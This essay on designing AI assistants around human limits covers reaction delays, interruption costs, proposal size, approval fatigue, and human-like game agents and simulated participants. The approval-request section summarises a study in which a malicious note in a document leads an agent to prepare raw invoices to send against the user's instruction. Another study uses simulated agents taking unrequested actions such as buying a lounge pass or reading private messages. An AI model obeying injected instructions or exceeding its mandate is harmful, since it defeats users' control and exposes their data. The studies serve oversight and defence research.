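The two long warnings use the same ten words, but putting the instruction first saves 72 metres. If the driver has to start slowing within two seconds, "Slow down!" works but the first long warning comes too late. An assistant that ignored these delays would treat all three warnings as equally fast, and might wait until the last moment to give any of them.

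The rest of the sentence can still be useful, because a driver who doesn't know why he is slowing may speed up again too soon. The driving model assumes that a message of n words keeps the driver slowing for 2n − 2 word-lengths. That is 0.6 seconds for "Slow down!" and 5.4 seconds for ten words, although the messages in the experiments had only two to five words. Nobody measured this formula on drivers.

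Hsu and colleagues trained an assistant by trial and error to choose when to speak, on what topic, how early in the message to give the instruction, and how long to speak. It then picked a matching sentence from a list written by a language model, which had also estimated how much a listener would understand after each word. They used three simulated settings. In the first, a pilot lands a spacecraft among danger zones that only the assistant can see. In the second, a driver passes three merging points and wrongly expects the other cars to give way. In the third, a cook in a shared kitchen can't see which work stations are occupied without getting close.

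| What the assistant allows for | Success, piloting | Success, driving |
|---|---|---|
| No delays | 22% | 28% |
| Speaking time | 94% | 87% |
| Speaking time and reaction delay | 97% | 93% |

Hsu and colleagues report a gain of more than 40% over methods that ignore delay, and in these two settings the gain was 75 and 65 percentage points. Almost all of it came from allowing for speaking time. Also allowing for reaction delay added little compared with the variation between training runs. All the people were simulated, and the kitchen was only a demonstration, in which the cook started moving after "Go down" and learned from the rest of the message that the stations were occupied.

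An assistant trained on delays averaging 0.6 seconds succeeded at least 96% of the time with pilots who reacted that fast or faster, but never with pilots who took 0.9 seconds. Even an assistant trained for 0.9-second delays succeeded only 11% of the time. Real reaction times have a long tail, so planning for the average is risky. In the earlier example, where the average is 0.55 seconds, about 4% of reactions take longer than 0.9 seconds.

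These drivers were also already driving, whereas someone who has been reading while the car drives itself has to look up, find the controls and work out what is happening. Taking over commonly takes several seconds, and at 30 metres per second the car travels 150 metres in five seconds. Better wording won't make up for that delay, so the car has to signal the driver earlier, or slow down by itself while the driver gets ready.

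The best length for a message depends on how much time the person has. In piloting, short commands and complete sentences worked equally well. In driving, complete sentences succeeded 97% of the time and short commands 93%, but that difference is within the variation between runs, and the model assumed that people follow longer messages for longer. In a harder piloting test that rewarded informative messages, the assistant learned to start with short commands and give longer ones once the spacecraft was stable. The same approach would suit Nora. In 3.6 seconds she walks about five metres, which is enough to miss a turning. The assistant should explain the route before she sets off, when she is also less likely to be near a doughnut, and say "turn left" at the corner.

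### How large a change to propose

Nobody has to react to a proposed edit or a new meal plan within a second, but they do have to judge it, and a large change is harder to judge than a small one. In the model from *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, whether someone accepts depends on what they would gain minus a penalty for the difficulty of judging the proposal:

probability of accepting = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (gain − penalty))).

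The penalty grows with the distance between the proposal and what the person has now. In a meal plan, distance could be the number of meals that change. The paper's example has a gain of t at distance t, a penalty of 0.5t², and α = 1:

| Distance | Gain | Penalty | Chance of acceptance | Chance × gain | Information about the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.62 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 4.0 |
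| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 18% | 0.55 | 12.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 2% | 0.07 | 4.5 |

The last column is the Fisher information, which measures how much one answer can reveal about how steeply this person's penalty grows. It equals t⁴p(1 − p), where p is the chance of acceptance. An answer reveals little when the change is small, because almost anyone can judge it, or when the change is huge, because almost everyone refuses it. The Fisher information peaks at a distance of about 3.03, where the person accepts about 17% of the time.

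An assistant would get the most from its next proposal at distance 2. It would learn three times as much at distance 3, although the person would probably say no. The paper proves that, as long as the penalty eventually outgrows the gain, the person is always more likely to refuse than accept at the most informative distance. A refusal can therefore be useful, but it is also ambiguous. Nora may refuse a new weekly menu because she dislikes it or because she can't face checking fourteen meals. If she accepts the same dishes one at a time, the second explanation is more likely.

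The paper's planner looks two proposals ahead. For each possible first proposal, it updates its beliefs about the person under each of the two answers, finds the best second proposal in each case, and averages the results. In one test, a simulated user wanted to reach the end of one of four branches of a corridor. The assistant didn't know which one, and had five proposals.

Going straight to the right end would gain the user 9.5, but at distance 6 the penalty is 0.3 × 36 = 10.8, so they would accept only 21% of the time. They would accept a move to the end of the corridor 57% of the time, and from there they would accept the right end 96% of the time. Splitting the journey helps because the penalty grows with the square of the distance. The planner reached the right end in 51.5% of runs, compared with 21.5% for a version that considered only the next proposal and 20% for one that also assumed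 an average penalty for everyone.

The planner had no advantage when distant proposals were easy to judge, because the simpler methods then nearly always succeeded. Its advantage also faded as the corridor itself became more valuable to the user. In the corridor test, a simpler variant beat it, with 76.5% success. This variant also looked two proposals ahead, but planned as if it would learn nothing from the first answer, although it did learn from the answers it got. The paper attributes this result to ordinary proposals already being informative in this task, which made planning to learn partly redundant. That explains why planning to learn didn't help, but not why it lowered success by 25 points.

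In a second task, designed so that the assistant had to test the user's preferences first, the full planner did better than the variant (81.5% against 55.5%). Breaking up large changes therefore seems the safer lesson for a real assistant, because whether to make proposals mainly to learn from the answers depends more on the task. No real people took part in either test.

### Whether to interrupt at all

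A message can be well timed and easy to judge and still not be worth the interruption. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, a paper that dates from 1999, compare the cost of interrupting someone with the cost of letting them find the message later. The assistant should interrupt when

expected wait until they would look anyway × expected loss per minute > expected cost of interrupting.

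Suppose a message for Nora has a 20% chance of being urgent, and an urgent message loses her $1 for every minute she leaves it unread. The expected loss is 20 cents a minute. If she will check her phone in half an hour anyway, telling her now is worth $6. Interrupting her costs $10 if she is in a meeting and $1 if she isn't, and there is a 70% chance she is in a meeting. The expected cost of interrupting is $7.30, so the assistant should wait. If she were going to check her phone in 40 minutes instead, telling her now would be worth $8 and the assistant should interrupt.

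Grouping messages can change whether an alert is worthwhile. Two such messages are worth $12 together, so one alert that covers both is worthwhile if it costs her $9. Horvitz and colleagues warn that adding the two values overstates the total if the messages are about the same thing. *Coordinates* (2013) describes a way to estimate the cost of an interruption. Its system lets people put a dollar value on being interrupted in different kinds of meeting, then weights that value by the probability that they are attending.

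Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, looked at how to combine automated services with direct control by the user, using a program that helped people schedule meetings. Such a program can act, ask first, or do nothing. Suppose an assistant thinks with probability p that Nora wants it to book a table. A wanted booking is worth 10 to her, an unwanted one −30, and answering a question takes attention worth 1. Then:

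- acting is worth 10p − 30(1 − p);
- asking is worth 10p − 1, if she always answers correctly;
- doing nothing is worth 0.

Asking is best whenever p is between 10% and about 97%. The range is wide because a question bothers the person only slightly, while an unwanted booking does them a lot of harm.

As Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Should Users Check?*, this rule covers one decision at a time, whereas an AI agent may take thirty steps that depend on each other. If step 3 of a 20-step task goes wrong and the person checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 18 steps. If the person also checks after step 5, it redoes three. Checking every step would avoid more rework, but the checks would take more time. Zhou and colleagues watched eight people supervise agents and found that they commonly checked the result, went back through the history to find the error, corrected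 it, and had the agent redo the rest. Their model places checks to minimise the expected total time for all this.

In a test of the schedule, 48 people monitored agents and repaired the agents' mistakes. Tasks took 13.5% less time with intermediate checks than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred the intermediate checks. The schedule is based on the assumption that people notice errors when asked to look.

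### Approving without reading

People often approve an AI agent's requests without checking them carefully. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that people aren't reading. But Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

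Anthropic used these results to promote an automatic check that replaces most of the requests and blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment where none of their own files were at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Even so, the decline over a session is what we would expect if approving had become a habit.

Such a low rate changes whether to ask at all. Suppose Nora approved everything she wanted but caught only 13.6% of unwanted bookings. Asking would then be worth

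10p − 0.864 × 30(1 − p) − 1.

At p = 90%, asking is worth 5.4 and acting without asking is worth 6. At p = 70%, asking is worth −1.8, so doing nothing is better. The range in which asking is the best choice shrinks from 10–97% to a narrow band around 75%. A developer who adds approval requests to make an agent safer, without checking how people answer them, may add little except interruptions.

Many users avoid approval requests altogether. The Decoder reports an Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users did so more often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved everything automatically. In 31, the request gave too little information to judge. For example, a request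 to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

An assistant that learns from approvals could misread them. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving rather than from growing trust. If Nora approves fifty purchases in a row, the assistant shouldn't treat her approvals as fifty independent pieces of evidence that she wants the purchases.

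These findings also conflict with the model of proposals above, in which people tend to refuse what they can't judge, whereas here they tend to approve it. This may be because someone who refuses an edit still has their existing document, while someone who refuses an agent's command holds up their own work. An assistant would have to learn whether each person tends to approve or refuse in each setting, for instance from how they handle requests when busy.

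### Fewer requests or better ones

An agent can ask for approval less often if people set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on every action, and a second decided only on those that an AI model referred to them. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

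| | Approve every action | AI model refers some | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved, when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who set their own rules got fewer approval requests, but the share of unrequested actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower, after adjustment, than among people asked to approve every action. The difference from the second group was 14.5 points but wasn't statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Setting their own rules also didn't reliably save people time once Yan included the time spent setting them.

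Participants mostly used the rules to postpone decisions, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 when asked. The approval rate is high partly because people who chose "never" didn't see those requests. But this selection can't explain why the group blocked less overall, since actions stopped by a "never" rule counted as blocked. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel that the remaining requests were safe. Yan's study can't test this, and some participants in the rules group joined in a later round without random assignment.

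Making fewer requests therefore doesn't automatically get each one more attention. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve the requests instead. In its example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note in a document leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file and ask to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so a request that shows only this last step gives the user no reason to refuse.

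They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, in one of four formats:

| What the request shows | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

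The last format showed, for example, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and was about to go to the auditor. It included the user's original instruction and links to the evidence, but users had to decide for themselves whether the action broke the instruction. Most of the improvement came from showing more information. Organising the information may have helped further, but the effect was uncertain, with an adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points and a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 worse. When the violation depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either format.

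Participants also knew that their task was to review requests, and half of the requests were unsafe. In ordinary use, nearly all requests are safe, so people get into the habit of approving them. At 33 seconds each, reading a hundred requests a day would take 55 minutes, and few people would keep doing it. The detailed format makes sense only for a few requests, and *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests saving stronger warnings for actions that are hard to undo.

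Asking users to approve a whole plan may also work better than asking them to approve each command. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. This may be because people read plans more carefully, or just because plans are more often wrong. Finding out which is true would require planting errors in plans, as Anthropic did with commands.

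The assistant could ask Nora once about the week's lunches and then book the tables, since she can cancel them. It should still ask before paying a large deposit, and say what she would lose by cancelling. With her consent, it could also plant a few errors in its questions, with no real consequences, to check whether she still reads them.

### When easy help narrows the choices

An assistant that fits its help to Nora's attention may stop showing her anything that takes effort to consider. If she readily accepts small changes to her lunch, it will keep proposing them. It will never learn that she could have judged a larger change, because small proposals reveal almost nothing about the penalty. If every café near her usual one is worse, small changes also can't lead her to a much better one across the river, or to cooking at home. She would have accepted the assistant's proposals without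 knowing what it had left out.

A defender of the proposal model can answer that using it doesn't mean chasing acceptance. In the corridor test, the planner used easy proposals as steps towards a distant goal, and reached it more often than planners that considered only the next answer. This reply is fair when the goal is the user's own. But the assistant chooses the steps, and the user can accept each one without agreeing to the goal. In Hossain and colleagues' invoice example, too, each action looks acceptable, but the result is something the user had forbidden.

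Making large changes easier to judge would be better than hiding them. In the example with the penalty of 0.5t², the person accepts a change of distance 3 only 18% of the time. If a clear comparison halved the penalty, they would accept the same change 68% of the time. The assistant can also show the end goal along with the first step, so that Nora knows she is considering cooking four evenings a week and not just tonight's soup.

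Large proposals don't have to interrupt her either. The assistant could keep a list of options it hasn't proposed, with the reason for each, and let her open it when she has time. Once a month it could pick one that she would probably refuse and explain it properly. If she refuses because she prefers her present lunches, the assistant would have better evidence of that preference than another month of small changes would provide.

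## Building human limits into the AI's own behaviour

Nora's assistant has to allow for the second she takes to react, but it doesn't have to take a second itself. Some developers do make an AI as slow or as error-prone as a person on purpose. Whether that makes sense depends on what the AI is for:

| What the AI is for | Why it might need human limits | Where the limits belong |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent in a game | People don't enjoy or learn much from a contest that reflexes decide | In the deployed system |
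| A teammate | The person has to predict what it will do and carry on from there | Mostly in its model of the person |
| A partner for training another AI | The other AI has to learn to cope with human delays and mistakes | Only in training |
| A stand-in for a person in tests | The results have to carry over to real people | In the simulation, not in the assistant under test |

An agent that makes choices on Nora's behalf is a separate case, because whether it should copy her biases depends on which of her preferences it serves.

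### Slowing an agent down

Game-playing AI used to beat people partly by being faster. In *At Human Speed*, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) tried to remove this advantage in Super Smash Bros. Melee, a fighting game that runs at 60 frames a second. An unrestricted agent can react within one frame, or about 17 milliseconds, while people take around 250. The researchers queued the agent's actions so that each took effect a fixed time after the agent chose it. Performance dropped sharply because the situation had changed by the time the agent's moves took effect.

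They then added a network that predicts the state of the game at the moment the action will take effect. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, an agent without this network lost all six games against a professional ranked 41st in the world. An agent with the network won three of eight, after less than half as much training.

To be a fair opponent, an agent needs a cap on how often it acts as well as a delay. Firoiu and colleagues point out that top professionals at StarCraft, another fast game, rarely exceed 400 actions a minute, while an agent that acts on every second frame takes 1,800.

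### Training partners with human reflexes

In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) trained an agent's simulated partners under limits taken from published measurements of people. They used a version of Lunar Lander in which one player controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters, so neither can land the spacecraft alone. The agent controlled the main engine and was meant to work with a stranger from the first game. Agents that train only with other AI agents often fail at this because they come to rely on habits that people don't share. Simmons and colleagues used simulated partners with human limits because recording enough human play to train on is expensive.

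Each partner has three delays:

- The processing delay, typically 80 to 110 milliseconds, means that the partner sees the game as it was a moment ago.
- The mechanical delay, typically 60 to 80 milliseconds, separates deciding to press a key from pressing it.
- The refractory period, typically 120 to 150 milliseconds, follows each new action, and the partner can't start another until it ends.

Every partner has its own typical values. Individual delays vary around them, with a long tail of slow responses, as in real reaction times. Each key press lasts at least 80 milliseconds.

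The partners' perception is limited too. By Weber's law, the smallest change a person can notice is a constant fraction of the original amount. Suppose a partner has a 10% threshold for speed and last noticed the spacecraft falling at 1.0. It acts as if the speed were still 1.0 until the true speed rises above 1.1 or falls below 0.9, so slow changes add up until the partner notices them. The thresholds range from 7% to 11% for speed and from 4.5% to 8% for tilt, and partners who are more sensitive to speed are also more sensitive to tilt. A percentage threshold alone would give partners superhuman precision when the spacecraft is almost still, so Simmons and colleagues also set a minimum noticeable change.

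The partners learned to fly alone under these limits. Simmons and colleagues then froze 45 of them and paired the main-engine agent with a randomly chosen one in each training game. The main-engine agent has no delays or thresholds of its own, so once trained it is as fast as any other agent.

### How human the partners are

To check how realistic the partners were, Simmons and colleagues had 20 novices play ten solo games each, and ran 45 constrained and 45 unconstrained agents on the same ten starting positions. They measured 22 features of each player's style and compared the groups by energy distance, which is zero if two groups play identically and grows as their play diverges.

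The constrained agents were at a distance of 4.12 from the people, and the unconstrained agents were at 7.41. Random halves of the human sample were 1.19 apart, with a 95% interval from 0.57 to 3.03. The limits made the agents more like people, but the constrained agents were still about three and a half times as far from people as people were from each other. Because the sample had only 20 people, the order of the two groups of agents is much more certain than the distances.

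| | People | Constrained agents | Unconstrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-thruster presses per second | 0.94 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Average length of a main-engine press | 562 ms | 353 ms | 98 ms |
| Share of time with no thruster firing | 45% | 31% | 45% |
| Bias towards one side | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Time taken to correct a tilt | 286 ms | 131 ms | 146 ms |

The constrained agents were closer to people on 15 of the 22 features. On five, including the last three in the table, they were further from people by every measure Simmons and colleagues used. They also varied much less than people in how long they held the main engine on.

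The tilt result is odd because 131 milliseconds is less than the combined processing and mechanical delays of 140 to 190 milliseconds. The agents were probably reacting before the tilt was large. The perceptual limits don't cover the speed of rotation, which gives the agents a clean signal of the coming tilt. The agents had learned in training to get round the limit, much as the prediction network did in the fighting game. An agent can stay within a human limit and still behave unlike a human, so developers have to check its behaviour as well as its settings.

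### Does training with them help?

Simmons and colleagues compared their main-engine agent with agents from three other training methods. They paired all of them with new simulated partners and recorded the average score:

| Main-engine agent trained with | New partners of the same kind | Partners of the other three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained partners | 203.4 | 266.6 |
| A population of unconstrained agents | 277.9 | 242.9 |
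| Agents saved at different stages of learning | 280.1 | 232.6 |
| One partner that learned alongside it | 242.7 | 222.7 |

Only the agent trained with constrained partners scored higher with unfamiliar kinds of partner than with the kind it trained with. But constrained partners are the hardest for every agent to work with, so almost any change of partner would have raised its score. It is fairer to compare two agents on the same partners, of kinds that neither has trained with. In these comparisons, the agent trained with constrained partners did about as well as the two best alternatives and beat the agent that had learned alongside one partner by 27.5 points.

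Practising with slow, inconsistent partners therefore didn't make the agent worse with capable ones. It might also make the agent better with people, who are slow and inconsistent too, but no people took part in these pairings. Simmons and colleagues have ethical approval for a study in which 100 people will play with all four kinds of agent, and have scheduled it but not yet reported results.

### Learning limits from chess games

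A developer can also train a network to imitate recorded human behaviour, mistakes included, instead of choosing the limits. Chess suits this well because websites store enormous numbers of games with the players' ratings and clock times. The Maia networks, first published in 2020, learned to predict the moves of players at a given rating. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a network called Allie on 91 million games to predict moves, thinking times and resignations. The move Allie predicted as most likely matched the human move 56% of the time, compared with 52% for Maia.

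Imitation doesn't reproduce skill very accurately. Imitations of weak players can be stronger than the players themselves, because each person's odd mistakes average out. Imitations of strong players are too weak, probably because a network that picks moves without searching ahead leaves out the calculation that strong players do. Zhang and colleagues added some calculation back by having Allie search further ahead in positions where it expected a person to think for longer. They tested this with 2,412 players over 7,483 games. Against opponents rated about 2500 Elo, Allie performed at 2136 without search and at 2528 with it. Averaged over all levels of opponent, the gap between Allie's strength and its opponents' was 127 points without search, 80 with the same amount of search spread evenly over all positions, and 49 with more search in the positions where people were expected to think for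 longer.

Many players liked Allie, and some said it made human mistakes. Others complained that it blundered late in the game and thought for too long when there was only one sensible move. They all knew they were playing a bot, which may have influenced their opinions.

The clock is a limit that most of these networks couldn't reproduce. Maia's developers had removed all positions after a player's time first fell below 30 seconds, and Allie doesn't see how much time is left. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained two nearly identical networks, one of which sees the clock. When players had less than 5% of their starting time left, the results were:

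| | People | Network that sees the clock | Network that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions in which they blunder | 11.6% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Average thinking time (the networks' predictions) | 1.2 s | 1.3 s | 3.1 s |

The network without a clock has learned an average of calm and hurried play, so it plays slightly too badly when there is plenty of time and too well when there isn't. Adding the clock improved move prediction by only 0.7 percentage points over all positions, which shows that an overall accuracy score can hide the effect of a specific limit. Dziwniel and Lu also predict a separate thinking time for each possible move, which might fix the long pauses before obvious moves that annoyed Allie's opponents. They tested everything on recorded games, so nobody knows yet whether players would notice the difference. *Otter* (2026) describes another network that uses the clock, along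 with the last 20 moves.

### Search that stays close to human play

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et al., 2021) combines imitation with planning more generally. Its agent looks for valuable actions but is penalised for departing from what a model trained to imitate people would do. In the paper's method for Diplomacy, a strategy game about alliances, the penalty works as in the earlier model of habit, with the imitation model as the default. A small α makes the agent mostly copy people, while a large α lets it depart from them whenever another action is worth more.

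In chess and Go, the researchers found that making the agent stronger made it less human only beyond a certain point. Adding search to a Maia network raised its accuracy in predicting the moves of players rated about 1900 from 53.2% to 54.3%. Letting the search depart further from human play lowered the accuracy to 52.4%. At some settings the agent won more than 90% of its games against the version that only imitated people and still predicted human moves better. A developer building a skilled opponent may therefore not have to trade strength for realism until the agent is stronger than the people it imitates.

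### Teammates who allow for weaker partners

A good teammate has to account for its partner's limits, but it can usually do so without sharing them. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* with chess teams made up of one strong player and one weak one. Before every move, a coin toss decided which of the two would make it, and they could not consult each other. The standard strong player was Leela, a superhuman engine. The weak players were Maia networks that imitate people rated about 1100.

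Leela tends to play moves that are excellent if the right follow-up comes next, but the weak partner often can't find it. One of the researchers' agents simulated who might play the next two moves and chose the move with the best average result. Its team scored 66% against Leela's team, although the same agent scored 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. Another agent scored under 1% against Leela alone, but its team scored 60% in a variant where the strong player names a type of piece and the weak player decides how to move it.

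This advantage came from modelling the partner, not from being weak, since the team didn't get the same benefit when Hamade and colleagues put a Maia network in the strong player's place. Similarly, if Nora's phone battery is low, the best route to the café may be a slightly longer one with a single turn, because she could finish it without help.

The partners in Hamade and colleagues' work were all simulated, but an experiment with real people supports a similar design. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent for a version of Diplomacy in which players have to cooperate to do well but can't talk, so they can signal their intentions only through their moves. An earlier agent that learned without human data was superhuman in a two-player version but did badly in the full seven-player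 game unless the other players were copies of itself. The new agent, Diplodocus, assumes when planning that the other players will stay close to human play, but follows human play less closely itself.

Bakhtin and colleagues ran 200 anonymous games of Diplomacy with 62 people, with one AI agent and six people in each game. Two versions of the AI agent Diplodocus had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games. This shows that an agent can follow people's conventions well enough to win without limiting its play to their level. It doesn't prove that the agent was a pleasant partner, because Diplomacy also rewards betrayal.

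### A model trained on psychology experiments

To imitate human behaviour beyond games, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained the language model Llama 3.1 on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which contained more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The resulting model, Centaur, takes a description of an experiment and the choices a person has made so far, and predicts their next choice.

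Centaur assigned an average probability of 64% to the choices made by participants who weren't in its training data, compared with 57% for specialised cognitive models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. (These are geometric averages, calculated from the published scores.) It also predicted people's choices well in experiments with an unfamiliar story or an extra option, and it predicted their answers better than Llama did in logical reasoning, which was not covered in the training data.

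However, predicting someone's next choice is much easier than making a series of choices as they would. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain why with a task in which the better of two options changes halfway through. Suppose a person makes 100 choices and switches once, soon after the change. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right 98 times out of 99, but if it made the choices itself, it would never switch.

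Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on its own in a task like this. It switched only weakly on average, and in some runs never switched, even though it had predicted the next choice better than Llama. The choices it predicted came from a simple learning model, not from people. In a card-sorting test that wasn't in its training data, Centaur kept applying outdated rules much more often than people do.

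Binz and colleagues report that Centaur, running on its own in a task about exploring two options, earned about as much as people and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues found that, unlike people, it didn't adjust its exploration to the number of choices left. These findings seem to conflict, but both could be right, since total earnings can match even when the choices come in a different order. The order matters more than the total for testing an assistant, because the assistant has to decide when to step in.

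Centaur's limits can also differ from people's. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers (2025) reported in posts about the model that it sometimes repeated a list of 256 digits perfectly, while most people manage about seven. When he asked it to respond within a millisecond, its answers were still accurate. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur's uncertainty about a choice predicts well how long people take to make it, but this doesn't slow Centaur down. A developer who used Centaur to test how many items a spoken reminder can contain might conclude that there is no limit.

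*Not Even Wrong* (2025) raises the more fundamental objection that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism that could produce the behaviour. Namazova and colleagues reply in effect that a stand-in for people doesn't need a mechanism, as long as it behaves realistically. This seems right for tests that resemble the training data. A mechanism becomes useful when an assistant puts people in a new situation. A theory of memory, for example, at least predicts what should happen when a list to be remembered gets longer. Some evidence also suggests that Centaur relies less on the situation than it should. When testers deleted the instructions, or everything except the choices, it still generally predicted the next choice better than the specialised models did.

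More recent work is more encouraging. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories from the choices of Centaur's simulated participants. Tests on ten experiments with real people showed that such theories can generalise to humans. Simulated participants may therefore be good enough to suggest ideas, even if they can't replace the final test on real people. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) uses data from 601 people who each did several tasks, so that a model can learn how one person's choices in one task relate to their choices in another. The resulting model predicted choices somewhat better than Centaur in every comparison. This is closer to what Nora's developers need, because they want to simulate her rather than the average participant.

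### Asking a language model to play the person

The easiest method is to describe Nora to an ordinary language model and ask it to answer as she would. However, the model may fill gaps in the description with its own defaults, which can be more patient and calculating than people are.

Erdem and Ashok (2025) measured some of these defaults in *Artificial Finance*. They asked seven early-2025 models 14 financial questions, 100 times each, and compared the median answers with those of people in 53 countries. The models' median price for a 60% chance of $100 was $60, exactly the expected value. The median across all countries and models was about $14.

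Two of the questions reveal β and δ. Let X be the payment in one year, and Y the payment in ten years, that would be as good as $100 now. Under β–δ discounting, 100 = βδX and 100 = βδ¹⁰Y, so

δ = (X/Y)^(1/9) and β = 100/(δX).

| | X | Y | δ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the models | $105 | $259 | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| Median of the countries and models together | $200 | $1,000 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

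The last two columns apply the formulas to the median answers, so they are only illustrations. Erdem and Ashok calculated β and δ separately for each model and country, and found that the models' values were higher than those of almost every country. They also report that four models had a δ above 1, but their table makes this hard to believe. Every model had a median X of $110 or less and a median Y of $150 or more, which gives a δ of 0.97 or less.

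The human β of 0.60 shouldn't be taken literally either. It is far below the pooled estimate of 0.94 for money, and answers about payments ten years away probably contain a lot of the valuation errors discussed earlier. A realistic stand-in would have to reproduce those errors too, whatever causes them.

Suppose a developer tests the assistant from the tax-form example on a simulated Nora with a β of 1.05. The simulated Nora does the form on day 1, so deadlines and reminders appear useless, but the real Nora puts it off until the last day. Testing on a simulated user who is too rational makes even a good assistant look unnecessary.

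Erdem and Ashok, however, asked the models for their own preferences rather than those of a person they were playing. Their results therefore show the models' defaults, not that the models would predict the same preferences in people. They cite earlier work in which giving GPT-4 a persona brought it closer to human caution about risk, and in which training on human choices also helped. So before relying on a simulated person, a developer should test it on choices for which human answers exist. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) provides a broader check, putting simulated participants through 12 published studies and comparing them with people on 45 findings supported by follow-up research. It tests them with no role, with an instruction to act as a participant, and with details such as age and occupation, so the results can show whether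 a longer description helps.

### When copied errors matter

The best measurements of how accurately AI systems copy human errors come from games, where mistakes do little harm. A chess coach may even want a program that copies errors, since one that makes the same mistakes as a pupil can show the pupil what to practise. Copying human errors accurately would be a fault in a system that recommends drug doses or drives a car.

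Dziwniel and Lu found a way to remove some of the errors. When they changed their network's input to indicate that a hurried player had plenty of time, its blunder rate in the same positions fell from 11.4% to 9.0%. Such a setting is useful because it lets one network simulate both a calm and a hurried person. But most of the blunders remained, since people also blunder when they have time to think. Someone who wants good advice therefore needs a system built to give it, rather than an imitation of a person with one limit removed.

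Human reaction delays are easier to separate from the rest of a system. A simulated driver used to test warnings should react as slowly as a human, or the warnings will come too late for real drivers. But if a self-driving car delayed braking by 250 milliseconds to seem more human, it would travel another 7.5 metres at 30 metres per second before it began to slow. Other drivers do need to predict what the car will do. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a four-way stop, where a self-driving car should follow human conventions about who goes first. It can follow those conventions and still brake as soon as a child steps into the road.
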